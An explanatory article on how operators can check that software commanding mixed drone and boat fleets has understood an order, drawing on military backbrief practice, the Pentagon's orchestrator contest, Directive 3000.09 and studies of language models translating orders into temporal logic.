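# Checking how a machine has understood an order before it acts: backbriefs, plan previews and agent transparency

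## What there is to confirm when a machine is given an order

A subordinate can mishear or misunderstand an order, so armies have subordinates repeat it or explain how they will carry it out. A radio operator repeats a message to its sender (a read-back), and a unit leader who has had time to plan tells the commander how the unit will do the job (a backbrief). When the subordinate is software controlling uncrewed aircraft and boats, designers have to build an equivalent. The software can ask a question, restate the order in words, draw its plan on a map, give reasons for the plan, or steer the vehicles so that an onlooker can tell where they are heading. Each of these can expose a misreading, meaning a difference between what the person giving the order meant and what the machine will act on, while someone can still correct it.

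Suppose a naval officer has six small drones and four uncrewed boats under one piece of control software, and shortly before midnight speaks this order into a headset:

> Search the coast from the lighthouse to the river mouth. Give priority to fast boats. Keep radio silence. Stay clear of Karsa village. Report by 0600.

A tasking is an order that gives a person or machine a goal, with limits, timing and priorities, and leaves the rest to the recipient. An officer who tasks a group of drones, for example, does not say which drone flies where, how high, or in what sequence. Human-factors researchers call the officer's role supervisory control, in which one person directs machines that act on their own between instructions. A supervisor may not learn of a wrong turn for hours, whereas a remote pilot steering the drone would see it as it began.

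The order also leaves out the reason for it. Suppose the officer expects a raiding party to land before dawn and wants to know where, without alerting it. Armies call the purpose and desired end state of an operation the commander's intent, and commanders state it so that subordinates can adapt when the plan fails. A lieutenant who knew about the raiders would fill in much of what the order's five sentences omit, but the software has only those sentences and whatever its designers and databases supply.

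### Four misreadings of one order

Wind noise obscures part of the last line of the order, and the speech recogniser writes down 1600 where the officer said 0600. With ten extra hours available, the planner spreads the search over the whole day, and the report arrives hours after the raiders landed that morning.

Even with a perfect transcript, the software still has to match place names to locations. Its gazetteer, the list that links place names to coordinates, includes two places called Karsa, a fishing village on the shore and a hamlet fifteen kilometres inland. The software picks the hamlet and draws the keep-out zone there. Drones then fly low over the village all night, which the order allows as the software has interpreted it.

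A machine can get every word and place in an order right and still take the goal too literally. Told to "give priority to fast boats", the software ranks boats by measured speed. The raiders' speedboat, waiting off the beach with its engines stopped, has a speed of zero, so it ranks last, below the ferry. The officer meant boats that *can* go fast and assumed anyone would know this.

The last kind of misreading comes from a false belief about the world, which in software is a wrong entry in the data it uses to plan. To keep radio silence, the software shuts down every transmitter on its list. Two of the boats also carry transponders, but a maintenance record wrongly shows that technicians have removed them. The software has interpreted the order's words, places and goal correctly, but the two boats still broadcast their identity and position to nearby ships.

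The order is also ambiguous. The fleet must keep radio silence and report by 0600, but the officer has not said whether it may break silence to report. Software that chooses an interpretation without telling the officer may choose the wrong one.

### From order to execution

Between the officer's words and the movement of the vehicles lies a chain of steps:

1. The officer gives the order by voice, text or touch.
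2. The software reads it, turning the words into goals, limits and times that it can compute with, and then into a plan.
3. The software displays some part of that reading or plan.
4. The officer reviews the display against what he or she meant.
5. The officer approves, corrects or rejects it.
6. The vehicles execute the plan, and the software may change it on the way.

A confirmation step takes up the third, fourth and fifth links. It works only if the misreading is visible in what the software shows and the officer then notices it. The two conditions multiply:

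chance of catching a misreading = chance that the display shows it × chance that the officer notices it, given that the display shows it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of misreadings leave some trace on the screen and the officer spots 75% of those. The officer then catches 60% of all misreadings (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6), and the other 40% go ahead with the officer's approval. Designers cannot always raise one rate without affecting the other. A fuller display exposes more misreadings, but it also gives the officer more to read before midnight, which may lower the share the officer spots.

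The four misreadings need different checks to expose them. A line of text reading "report by 1600" is enough to reveal the misheard hour. Text would not reveal the error about the village, because "stay clear of Karsa" is exactly what the officer said. The officer would have to look at the shore on a map and notice that a zone is missing. Neither the transcript nor the map would reveal the rule about speed. For that, the software would have to print something like "ranking boats by current speed", and the officer would have to think of a boat at rest. The transponder error is the hardest to catch, because a display that draws on the faulty record will list all transmitters as off, and the officer would see nothing wrong with that line. Catching it takes information from another source, such as a mechanic who remembers the boats or a receiver on the quay.

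The check before launch matters more under radio silence, because the vehicles send nothing back once they leave. The officer therefore cannot spot a mistake until the report comes in.

### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The US military is now trying to buy software that takes orders of this kind. *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), published on 13 January, announced a contest with up to $100 million in prizes. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, offered the money together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). All three wanted software that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by vehicles of any make. Vendors had until 25 January to enter. The contest runs in sprints of growing difficulty, and a vendor that fails one drops out.

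Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then director of the DAWG, asked for command "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", without menus or programming. The coast order has all four. He also insisted that the human, whom he called the ethical decision maker, must always understand "what the system is doing and why". Taken strictly, this requirement applies to what the system is already doing, so a good live display of the fleet might satisfy it even if the officer had approved the wrong village an hour earlier.

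Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes two sample commands from the guidance for vendors, which differ in how much the software must interpret. One, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", leaves little room for error beyond mishearing. The other tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", so the software must find Line Bravo on a chart and decide what counts as a threat. The guidance also requires the orchestrator to work with intermittent communications, and perhaps eventually with no outside connection. Operators must therefore see a realistic picture of communications and of what the machines do on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is the closest the published requirements come to warning about false reassurance, though it concerns the state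 of the link and not the meaning of the order.

In a related experiment on 8 January, called Swarm Forge, a leader drone and three followers struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously, within seconds. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that one human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. At that pace there may be little room for correction later, so any check on what the operator meant has to come before the drones start.

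At least two successful bids in the Pentagon's drone swarm competition include OpenAI's open-source model, according to *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg reporter's article in the Los Angeles Times based on anonymous sources. Two of the sources said the model would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting. Several others said defense officials thought it important to limit generative AI to translation and keep it from controlling the drones.

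The restriction limits what a language model can set in motion, but it does much less to prevent misreadings, because most of them happen during translation. The wrong hour and the wrong Karsa are both introduced while the software is turning speech into instructions, and in many designs the rule that ranks boats by speed would be too. A separate program that flew the drones flawlessly would still carry out all three errors. The stakes also rise as the contest goes on. The first phase involves only software, and live vehicles follow. The Pentagon's description of the later stages includes "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination".

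By November 2026 the entries had gone through live tests. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced on 19 November that it had advanced the programme. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), a repost of the announcement, the evaluation focused on technology that lets operators "task, manage and understand" autonomous systems across many kinds of vehicle. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that evaluators considered whether each entry reduced the operator's workload and whether it could integrate a range of uncrewed systems. The department plans to publish results when the competition ends. Until then outsiders cannot tell whether anyone counted how many misread orders the operators caught. Workload is an awkward measure of how well operators catch such errors, because checking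 a restatement adds work and a vendor can reduce workload by showing the operator less.

The organisation that would use such software is also moving quickly. Max Strasiser, the Navy SEAL who speaks for the orchestrator in the November announcement, is chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, the team setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that a memo Strasiser co-signed on 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operational capability. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, another Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The principles describe a future shift from current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions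 with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If such systems do come into use, the human would have to catch a misreading while the machine was already acting on it, because there would be no approval step beforehand.

### What Directive 3000.09 asks of the interface

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The version that took effect on 25 January 2023 sets three requirements for the interface operators use to make decisions about engaging targets. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by clearly indicating which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. It must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching system functions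 on and off.

The directive does not require the system to restate an order before acting on it. The phrase about which actions the system will perform comes closest. It could be read generously as a call for a plan preview, but it more plainly describes a division of labour between person and machine. Status information can tell an operator that a drone is airborne with half its battery left, even if the drone is circling the wrong village. The directive also asks for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, which leaves the explaining to people.

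Another provision requires weapon systems to complete engagements within a time frame, an area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and to terminate the engagement or get more input from the operator if they cannot. This would not catch a misread order, because a machine can only check its actions against the intentions it has recorded. If it has stored 1600 as the deadline and Karsa as the hamlet, every check against those values will pass, and nothing will trigger a request for operator input.

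A misread order that ended in a strike on the wrong boat would fit two of the department's definitions. Its definition of failure includes "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes, and it defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Before some autonomous weapons are fielded, senior officials must also verify that the interface meets the three demands. The wording of an order can affect whether that review applies. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, and the directive excludes general classes of target from "specific groups". An armed version of the coast fleet, built to pick and attack "fast boats" on its own, would therefore count as autonomous.

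The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover the unarmed version. Its interface rules are also written for trained operators, whose training the armed services must certify. The orchestrator, as Breaking Defense describes the idea, would in theory let an ordinary service member command a whole group of vehicles without special training. A person who has never seen the software rank boats by speed has little reason to suspect that it might.

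These rules may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for using it to tighten the definitions because people routinely confuse categories such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Searches in early December 2026 found no reissued text, but the department may have issued one.

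## Backbriefs and read-backs between people

Suppose the officer on the coast gives the same order to a lieutenant whose crews fly the drones and steer the boats. The officer and lieutenant have up to four chances to catch a misreading before anyone leaves the quay, and each takes longer than the last.

| Practice | When | What the lieutenant does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back | As the message arrives | Repeats the words | Transmission |
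| Confirmation brief | Straight after the order | States the purpose, the task and how it fits with other units' tasks | Understanding of the task |
| Backbrief | Once the lieutenant has a plan | Explains how the crews will do the job | The plan |
| Rehearsal | Once the crews have their own orders | Acts the plan out on a map, a model or the water | How the plan fits the ground and other units' plans |

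### Repeating the words

A read-back works only if the sender compares the repetition with the original. If the lieutenant misheard the order and says "1600", the officer can correct the mistake immediately. When an air traffic controller clears pilots to a new altitude, they read it back. A nurse who takes a test result over the telephone repeats the patient's name and the value to the laboratory. Emergency teams often add a third step. The doctor calls for a drug and a dose, the nurse repeats both, and the doctor confirms them. Clinicians call this closed-loop communication.

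The receiver can read back a message correctly without understanding it. For example, a clerk with no medical training can read back a potassium level. Read-backs therefore suit times, doses, frequencies and coordinates, where only one version is right and a single wrong digit matters. The sender must then listen to the read-back, a step controllers call the hearback. It fails when a pilot repeats the wrong altitude and the controller hears the number he or she expected. A spoken read-back also checks only what the receiver says, so the lieutenant can say "0600" and still write 1600 on the crews' briefing sheet.

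Even a perfect read-back does not correct faults in the order itself. The lieutenant can repeat "stay clear of Karsa village" while thinking of the inland hamlet, and "give priority to fast boats" while planning to chase the ferry. Repeating the order also won't reveal that raiders may land before dawn, because the officer never mentioned it.

### Stating the task and its purpose

To show that an order has been understood, the lieutenant has to describe the job in different words. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, a US Army lessons-learned text that follows the staff manual of May 1997, places the confirmation brief immediately after a subordinate leader receives instructions. The leader tells the higher commander how he or she understands the intent, what the unit's task and purpose are, and how its mission relates to those of other units.

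A lieutenant who had heard only the five sentences would struggle to state the officer's intent. The lieutenant might reasonably guess, "You want to know who is moving along the coast tonight." That is too broad, and hearing it would probably prompt the officer to mention the raiders. So the confirmation brief can expose an omission by the person who gave the order as well as a mistake by the person who received it.

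A backbrief should cover how a commander's mission relates to those of other units. In Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956, General Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders great freedom. They were to reach the Suez Canal within 48 hours without asking for more men or vehicles on the way. Once, an entire brigade watched while two others fought to capture an objective, though each of the three commanders might well have stated his own task correctly.

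The Army has not always used the same names for these practices. *Types of Rehearsals*, another lessons-learned text, describes two uses of the backbrief, one of which the 1997 scheme calls a confirmation brief. At the meeting where the commander gives the order, subordinates repeat what the commander wants them to do and why. They must also identify the implied tasks, which the order doesn't mention but the mission requires, and they should not leave until they can. Identifying these tasks shows that they have understood more than the order's wording. On the coast, an implied task for the lieutenant might be finding someone to carry the report by hand, in case radio silence still applies at 0600.

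A Marine Corps confirmation brief covers much of what the Army puts in a backbrief. According to Marine Corps University's training page *Confirmation Brief*, subordinate commanders give it after the transition brief and transition drills, which prepare a unit to move from planning to execution, so it serves as last-minute feedback. The commander uses it to find gaps in the plan, spot discrepancies between his plan and his subordinates' plans, and learn how they intend to accomplish the mission, according to the university's *Brief Purpose*. An engineer asked to give software "a confirmation brief" could reasonably build either a statement of the goal or an account of the whole plan, and the two would expose different errors.

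### Explaining the plan

The other use of the backbrief in *Types of Rehearsals* comes later, after subordinate commanders have made their plans. At battalion level, they brief the commander or the operations officer, ideally at a place that overlooks the area of operations.

Generals asked for backbriefs long before the term existed. Baillergeon and Sutherland (2008), in *Tactics 101*, reproduce a letter of 4 April 1864 in which Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Johnston's army and push as far as he could into the enemy's country. Grant did not lay down a plan of campaign and said he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but he asked Sherman to submit a plan of operations as early as he could.

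On the coast, the backbrief has a good chance of exposing the wrong Karsa and the wrong idea of a fast boat. When the lieutenant traces the keep-out zone on a chart, the officer sees that it is fifteen kilometres from the sea. If the lieutenant says the drones will go first to anything making more than 25 knots, the officer may remember that raiders often wait with their engines off. The order left both details to the lieutenant, so neither error could show until the lieutenant had filled them in.

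*Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations* tells higher commanders to use backbriefs to find problems in their own concept of the operation as well as in the subordinate's. For example, a lieutenant planning the last hour of the search will find that radio silence conflicts with the 0600 report.

What the commander learns depends partly on what the subordinate thinks is worth mentioning, so some units use a list of questions. *Battalion Commander's Backbrief to Brigade Commander* covers the tasks and purposes phase by phase, then the key terrain in the sector, the enemy's decision points, the main effort and the extra assets that support it. For the coast, an equivalent list might include "How will you decide which boat to look at first?", because a lieutenant who thought the answer was obvious might not mention it otherwise.

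Commanders can also hear about the same matter from two people. *Backbriefs*, an appendix to an Army manual for commanders, covers backbriefs by fire support officers, who plan artillery and other supporting fire for a unit. The fire support officer explains the fire plan to the commander, and brigade and task force commanders should also have their subordinate commanders explain in their own backbriefs how it will be carried out. Two accounts that sound sensible separately may conflict, for example if the fire support officer plans to fire at a bridge at dawn and a company commander expects to be on it then. The appendix also recommends a backbrief when a commander or fire support officer is new to the post, and when people are tired.

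### Acting it out

*Types of Rehearsals* classes the backbrief as a weak form of rehearsal that finds fewer problems than hands-on practice. It reports that 38% of task forces at the Army's combat training centres used backbriefs as their only form of rehearsal, and calls this unfortunate. It gives no error counts for either method, so the ranking is a trainer's judgement. The judgement is plausible because people who only talk through a plan can skip a step they would have to perform in hands-on practice.

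Rehearsals vary widely in how much of the real operation they include. *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations* lists six techniques, ranked from most to least time and resources required. A full dress rehearsal involves every soldier and system, if possible in the same weather and at the same time of day as the operation. A reduced force rehearsal takes only the leaders over the ground. Units can also move markers across a terrain model, a sketch map or a map, or talk through the critical parts over the radio. The text recommends sketch maps for confirmation briefs and backbriefs because units can use them almost anywhere, day or night.

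The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a rehearsal that needs little more than open ground. Tank commanders walk through a crossing on foot, in formation, calling out each move. They can look around to see where the other tanks will approach from and where they are likely to go. A commander who had pictured himself on the wrong flank would discover the mistake when he found a colleague there.

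Neither talking through the plan nor moving markers on a chart would reveal the transponders on the two boats, because the lieutenant relies on the same faulty maintenance record. A full dress rehearsal on the water might, if someone on the quay listened for the signal. It would also be the riskiest option, because raiders may be watching the coast and the signal might give the operation away. The same lessons-learned text warns that moving a large body of the force will attract the enemy's attention, and that a radio rehearsal exposes the unit to anyone monitoring the traffic.

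A rehearsal can also carry over mistakes from earlier steps. In a combined arms rehearsal, units that have already issued their own orders check that their plans work together. The U.S. Army's *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose* describes participants acting out the plan in real time. Apart from describing the forces to set the scene, they generally don't repeat what the order, confirmation brief or backbrief covered. This saves time, but if neither the officer nor the lieutenant noticed during the backbrief that the keep-out zone was wrong, the rehearsal might use the same wrong zone.

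Subordinates also need time to plan before they can rehearse. *Rehearsal Scripts* calls for enough time between the order and the larger unit's rehearsal for subordinate leaders to analyse the mission, compare courses of action and issue their own orders. An order given shortly before midnight, for a search that must end by 0600, leaves little time for that. The lieutenant would probably get a read-back and a hurried confirmation brief, and do the planning while the crews loaded the boats.

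### Sixteen company commanders and two surprises

In *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) give officers a reason to stay alert even after a good backbrief. Lawrence Shattuck, who taught at the US Military Academy at West Point, and David Woods, who worked at a cognitive engineering laboratory at Ohio State University, studied what happens when a subordinate has briefed back a plan and then an event occurs that the plan does not cover.

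Four active-duty battalion-sized units took part: two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real training scenario, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff spent a week turning it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Each battalion's four company commanders then had a week to write their company orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

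An investigator read both sets of orders and wrote two unexpected situations for each battalion. In one, the company could not carry out its assigned mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the other, the company succeeded more easily than planned and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander's statement of intent gave enough information to guide a response in both cases.

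The battalion commanders explained how they expected their company commanders to react to two situations. Each company commander then faced the same situations and reasoned aloud on video. The battalion commanders watched the recordings and judged whether the responses matched their own. Former battalion commanders also watched as neutral observers.

Sixteen company commanders with two situations each made 32 episodes. The battalion commanders accepted 17 responses (53%) as matching their intent. Shattuck and Woods thought that figure too generous and took out six:

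- In three episodes the company commander had chosen the right action by accident. He stayed where he was because he had misinterpreted the information in front of him, and staying happened to be what the battalion commander wanted.
- In another three the company commander's decision differed substantially from the battalion commander's, who had let it pass because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines".

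That left 11 matches out of 32, or 34%.

The six discarded episodes matter for confirmation because in each one a commander compared a subordinate's response with his own intention and approved it. They make up more than a third of the 17 approvals. A commander who looks only at the chosen action cannot detect a lucky match, because the action is right and only the reasoning could reveal the mistake. These commanders had the reasoning on tape. The lenient approvals are harder to attribute to poor evidence, because the difference between the response and the intention was visible.

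The recordings also gave some idea of why responses failed. Shattuck and Woods sorted the company commanders' remarks into six categories, among them the state of the forces, the need for more information, and references to procedures or to intent. Commanders who matched their superior began by establishing where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed generally didn't mention the intent. Some refused to act without more information, and some had been told about enemy units but left them out of their picture of the battle. One ordered a move his company didn't have time to complete. Others stuck to their assigned mission after a major event nearby put the larger objective at risk.

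Only some of these are misreadings of the order. The commander who misjudged how long a move would take may have understood what his superior wanted. The 34% therefore reflects both understanding and tactical skill, so a better order or a longer backbrief would have fixed only part of the shortfall.

### What the 34% can and cannot tell

All sixteen company commanders briefed their plans back, so the study can't show whether the backbrief helped. Without it, the 34% might have been lower or the same. To find out, a researcher would have to assign some companies at random to skip the backbrief, give everyone the same surprises and compare the rates. Shattuck and Woods do show that officers can go through the whole procedure, with a week to prepare, and still often diverge from their commander once the plan no longer applies.

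The sample is also small. If the 32 episodes were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval around 34% would run from about 20% to 52%. But each battalion commander's order and judgement influenced eight of the episodes, so they were not independent and the true uncertainty is probably wider. Shattuck and Woods don't report how often two experienced battalion commanders would agree with each other when shown the same situation. Tactical problems often have more than one good answer, so some of the mismatches may have been sound decisions that the commander hadn't thought of.

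Because the investigator designed every episode so that the written plan would not be enough, 34% is not the success rate for ordinary orders either. How often plans fall short in practice depends on the work, and in some fields it happens a lot. Shattuck and Woods cite a 1987 field study by Woods and two colleagues, in which technicians solved problems with the help of an expert system, an early kind of advisory software. The correct route to a solution departed from the predetermined one in 78% of cases.

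One feature of the design probably favoured the battalions. The battalion commanders and their operations officers knew the research was about communicating intent, so they had a reason to write their statements carefully. The company commanders believed they were practising how to develop orders.

### Asking about events outside the plan

A backbrief covers the plan that the subordinate expects to carry out. The surprises in the experiment fell outside that plan, where only the purpose and the desired end state could guide subordinates. Shattuck and Woods found that commanders often filled their intent statements with method, describing one route to the goal step by step. This gave little help to a company commander who found the route blocked. A subordinate can brief such a route back without an error and still not know what to do if it is blocked.

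They suggest testing a subordinate's understanding of intent by asking about hypothetical situations. The officer on the coast might ask, "If you see them land at two in the morning, do you break silence to tell me?" A lieutenant who would wait until 0600 thinks radio silence matters most, while one who would transmit at once thinks the warning does. The officer might want either, and the two lieutenants' plans for a quiet night could look identical.

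Shattuck's experimental procedure can also serve as training in the same skill. A battalion's executive officer writes three to five situation reports in which the plan has failed, or has succeeded too well, but the intent still holds. The commander reasons aloud on video about what each subordinate should do, the subordinates do the same separately, and they all watch the recordings together. Comparing their reasoning as well as their decisions would show when a subordinate matched the commander only by luck. But this takes far longer than asking a question at the end of a backbrief, and no list of situations covers everything that might happen at sea. The same difficulty arises when a machine's plan changes after approval.

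### What the lieutenant brings to the conversation

These practices developed between people who already had much in common. In the Army's account of the combined arms rehearsal, a commander tells his subordinates to act like an offensive line in pass blocking. One position is the centre, another is the guard, and a third will take the blow and push the attacker outside. With this comparison he can explain several units' tasks and how they relate in a few sentences, provided that everyone present knows American football. The lieutenant on the coast can draw on experience too, since someone who has bought fish in Karsa won't confuse it with a hamlet in the hills.

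Despite their shared training, some battalion and company commanders in the experiment disagreed about the meaning of doctrinal terms. Two officers may both use "delay" confidently, for example, but expect different movements. The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and the data suggested no link between that time and how well they matched the commander's intent. With sixteen people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but it does not support the idea that an officer who has served longer under a commander needs less checking.

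A human subordinate also explains a plan they made and will help carry out, so if the explanation falters, the officer hearing it has some reason to suspect that the plan is weak at that point. Software, however, may produce its restatement separately from the plan it executes.

The lieutenant can also object. One question on the checklist for battalion commanders is whether the commander agrees with the intelligence officer's analysis of the enemy and, if not, what he believes the enemy will do. A subordinate who answers honestly may reveal that the order rests on a mistake, which no check of his understanding would find.

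Even a request for clarification can improve an order. A brigade commander at the National Training Center in California wrote a long statement of intent, most of which told each unit how to do its part. Later in the exercise, a battalion commander asked him to clarify his unit's mission. The brigade commander, somewhat frustrated, replied in a few sentences that this mission was his priority and that another task force would not get through if the battalion got it wrong. His reply was arguably clearer than his written statement, and he gave it only because a subordinate had asked. The lieutenant on the quay can likewise ask whether the report matters more than radio silence, and keep the boats tied up until the officer answers.

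## How a machine turns an order into a plan and restates it

The order changes form several times between the officer's headset and the boats' engines, and each conversion can introduce an error. When software restates the order, it describes one of these forms, so the restatement can expose mistakes the software made before reaching that form, but not later ones.

### Six conversions

| Conversion | Typical error | Record the software could show |
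|---|---|---|
| Speech to text | "0600" becomes "1600" | The transcript and the recording |
| Text to goals and limits | "Fast boats" becomes a ranking by current speed | The formal task |
| Names to map objects | "Karsa" becomes the inland hamlet | The chosen coordinates, and the other Karsa if the software logs rejected matches |
| Filling in missing values | "Stay clear" becomes a margin of 50 metres | The value, often with no sign that the officer never gave it |
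| Goals to a plan | The drones reach the likeliest landing beach last, at 0555 | Routes and times, but rarely the alternatives that the planner discarded |
| Plan to vehicle commands | A drone treats heights above ground as heights above sea level and flies too low over the cliffs | The command file, which the software can read back from the vehicle |

The formal task is the order in a form that a planning program can compute with. It may be a filled-in form, a piece of code or a formula in temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds words such as *always*, *eventually* and *until* to ordinary logic. Part of the coast order might become:

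> always (not in Karsa) and always (not transmitting) and eventually (report sent)

LTL has no clock, so the 0600 deadline needs a related notation, signal temporal logic (STL), which attaches time limits to these words.

Software can run some checks automatically once an order is written as a formula. Suppose the order requires both radio silence and a report, and the software has a rule that sending a report requires transmitting. A solver can prove that no plan meets all three conditions, and the software can then warn the officer about the conflict. A simple paraphrase might repeat both instructions without comment.

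Translation into logic also has its own typical errors. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found mostly good results, but language models often reversed an if-then rule in one requirement. In another, which let the person who started a call talk while everyone else only listened, they often left out either the talker or the listeners. Suppose the officer had added, "If you see a landing, break silence." The reversed rule would let a drone transmit only if it had seen a landing, and would also let it stay silent after seeing one.

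### Calling a play

Designers can avoid much of this translation by limiting how the officer phrases the order. Miller and Parasuraman argued in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007) that delegation requires a supervisor and subordinates to share a hierarchical model of the tasks, so that the supervisor can hand over a whole job or just one part of it. They took the idea of a playbook from team sports, where a coach calls a named play and the players already know what to do. Their prototype planned missions for uncrewed aircraft.

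The US military built a larger version called IMPACT, which researchers later used for experiments on agent transparency. The operator chooses a type of play and a location. The software then allocates vehicles, plans routes and recommends courses of action, according to *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017). The paper's evaluation indicated that IMPACT helped operators effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base.

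For the coast search, the officer would call a play such as "search coastline" and fill in its slots: two points on the map, a deadline, a keep-out zone and a rule for ranking boats. If the officer outlines the village by hand, the software doesn't need the gazetteer and can't pick the wrong Karsa. The ranking slot might offer current speed, size or distance from shore. An officer looking for boats that *can* go fast would notice that this option is missing, whereas software interpreting free speech could use current speed without showing that it had done so.

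The play still contains values that the officer did not choose, such as the drones' height. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argued that automation can save people work only if they don't have to follow everything it does and why. He proposed that what a person delegates should shape what the machine reports back. A filled-in play suits this approach because the software can separate the values the officer chose from those it filled in, and highlight any that depart from the usual play.

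Playbooks limit what an officer can order. A play for searching a coastline may have no slot for "follow any boat that turns back when it sees the ferry". The orchestrator's sponsors asked for plain language without menus, partly to avoid such limits. As a compromise, a language model could listen to the order and fill in the play, and the officer would then check the same completed play that the planner reads. However, any part of the order that fits no slot could be lost without warning, so the software should also list the words it did not use.

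### How accurately models translate free text

Language models are good at the grammar of orders but much worse at connecting words to the actions and objects they refer to. English, Walker and colleagues tested the two skills separately in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), using three settings, a warehouse, traffic lights and search-and-rescue missions. When they replaced actions and objects with placeholders, as in "prop_1 until prop_2", a small model trained for the job translated every sentence into temporal logic correctly in all three settings.

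English and colleagues then had three general-purpose GPT models match phrases to the actions and objects in each setting. In search and rescue, the best model matched 82% of individual phrases correctly, but it matched every phrase correctly in only 69% of orders. In the warehouse, the best score for whole orders was 13%. They also assembled three complete systems from the best components. The best system scored from 46% in the warehouse to 60% at the traffic lights, and the other two scored between 26% and 38%. All three systems scored well above 13% in the warehouse, so the test of the complete systems probably let some wrong matches through.

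Newer models also make many errors when the logic is complicated. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 formulas and expressed each in four English versions, making 5,900 pairs. Without worked examples, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68% correctly and GPT-5.5 63% when the sentences used placeholders. When the sentences referred to coloured regions on a robot's map, Opus 4.7 translated 48% correctly.

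A short order to search a coast is probably easier to translate than many of these sentences. Bayat and colleagues built the formulas at random, some with as many as 80 elements, and few people would speak that way. Some of the English was faulty. After reviewing the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly, the researchers rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. Accuracy fell as the logic became more complex, but sentence length mattered much less. A brief order with an "unless" inside an "until" may therefore be riskier than a long list of simple instructions.

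Faulty test material also affects the results in *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2 was given twenty worked examples and got 48% of its translations into temporal logic wrong, but 114 of the instructions in the benchmark appear with conflicting "correct" formulas. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained for this notation had an error rate of about 2%. However, it was tested on a benchmark from those same researchers, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform in an unfamiliar setting.

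Most formulas with the wrong meaning still pass automatic checks. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that wrote grammatical formulas 94% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 28% of the time. The researchers also checked whether each formula could be satisfied and whether it was trivial, and 86% of the outputs passed all the checks. At least 58% of the outputs therefore passed with the wrong meaning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap for the planning language PDDL. Models wrote grammatical tasks more than 96% of the time, but only 25% to 34% were correct in meaning on a benchmark called Planetarium.

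None of these studies tested spoken military orders, and newer models may do better. But a vendor can't always use the strongest model, particularly if the software must work without an outside connection. One source in the Los Angeles Times article said, for example, that bidders in the Pentagon contest would not get OpenAI's most advanced models.

### Restating what the vehicles will execute

Suppose the software has matched Karsa to the inland hamlet and stored a keep-out polygon with its corners in the hills. It could restate this limit in three ways:

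| Source of the restatement | What the officer reads |
|---|---|
| The transcript | "All vehicles will stay clear of Karsa village." |
| The polygon's label | "All vehicles will stay out of zone KARSA." |
| The polygon's coordinates | "All vehicles will stay out of a zone 1 km wide, 15 km inland. The zone does not touch the search area." |

The officer would probably approve the restatement drawn from the transcript, because it repeats the order. The label comes from the formal task, but it does not reveal the error either, because the software copied the name along with the wrong location. Only the coordinates show that the zone is in the wrong place. A restatement therefore has to come from the data that the vehicles will act on, and describe those data by properties the officer can check, such as distance and size.

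The software can also test whether a limit affects the plan. If the routes are the same with and without the keep-out zone, either the officer asked for something unnecessary or the software put the zone in the wrong place. In either case, the software should show on the screen that the zone made no difference.

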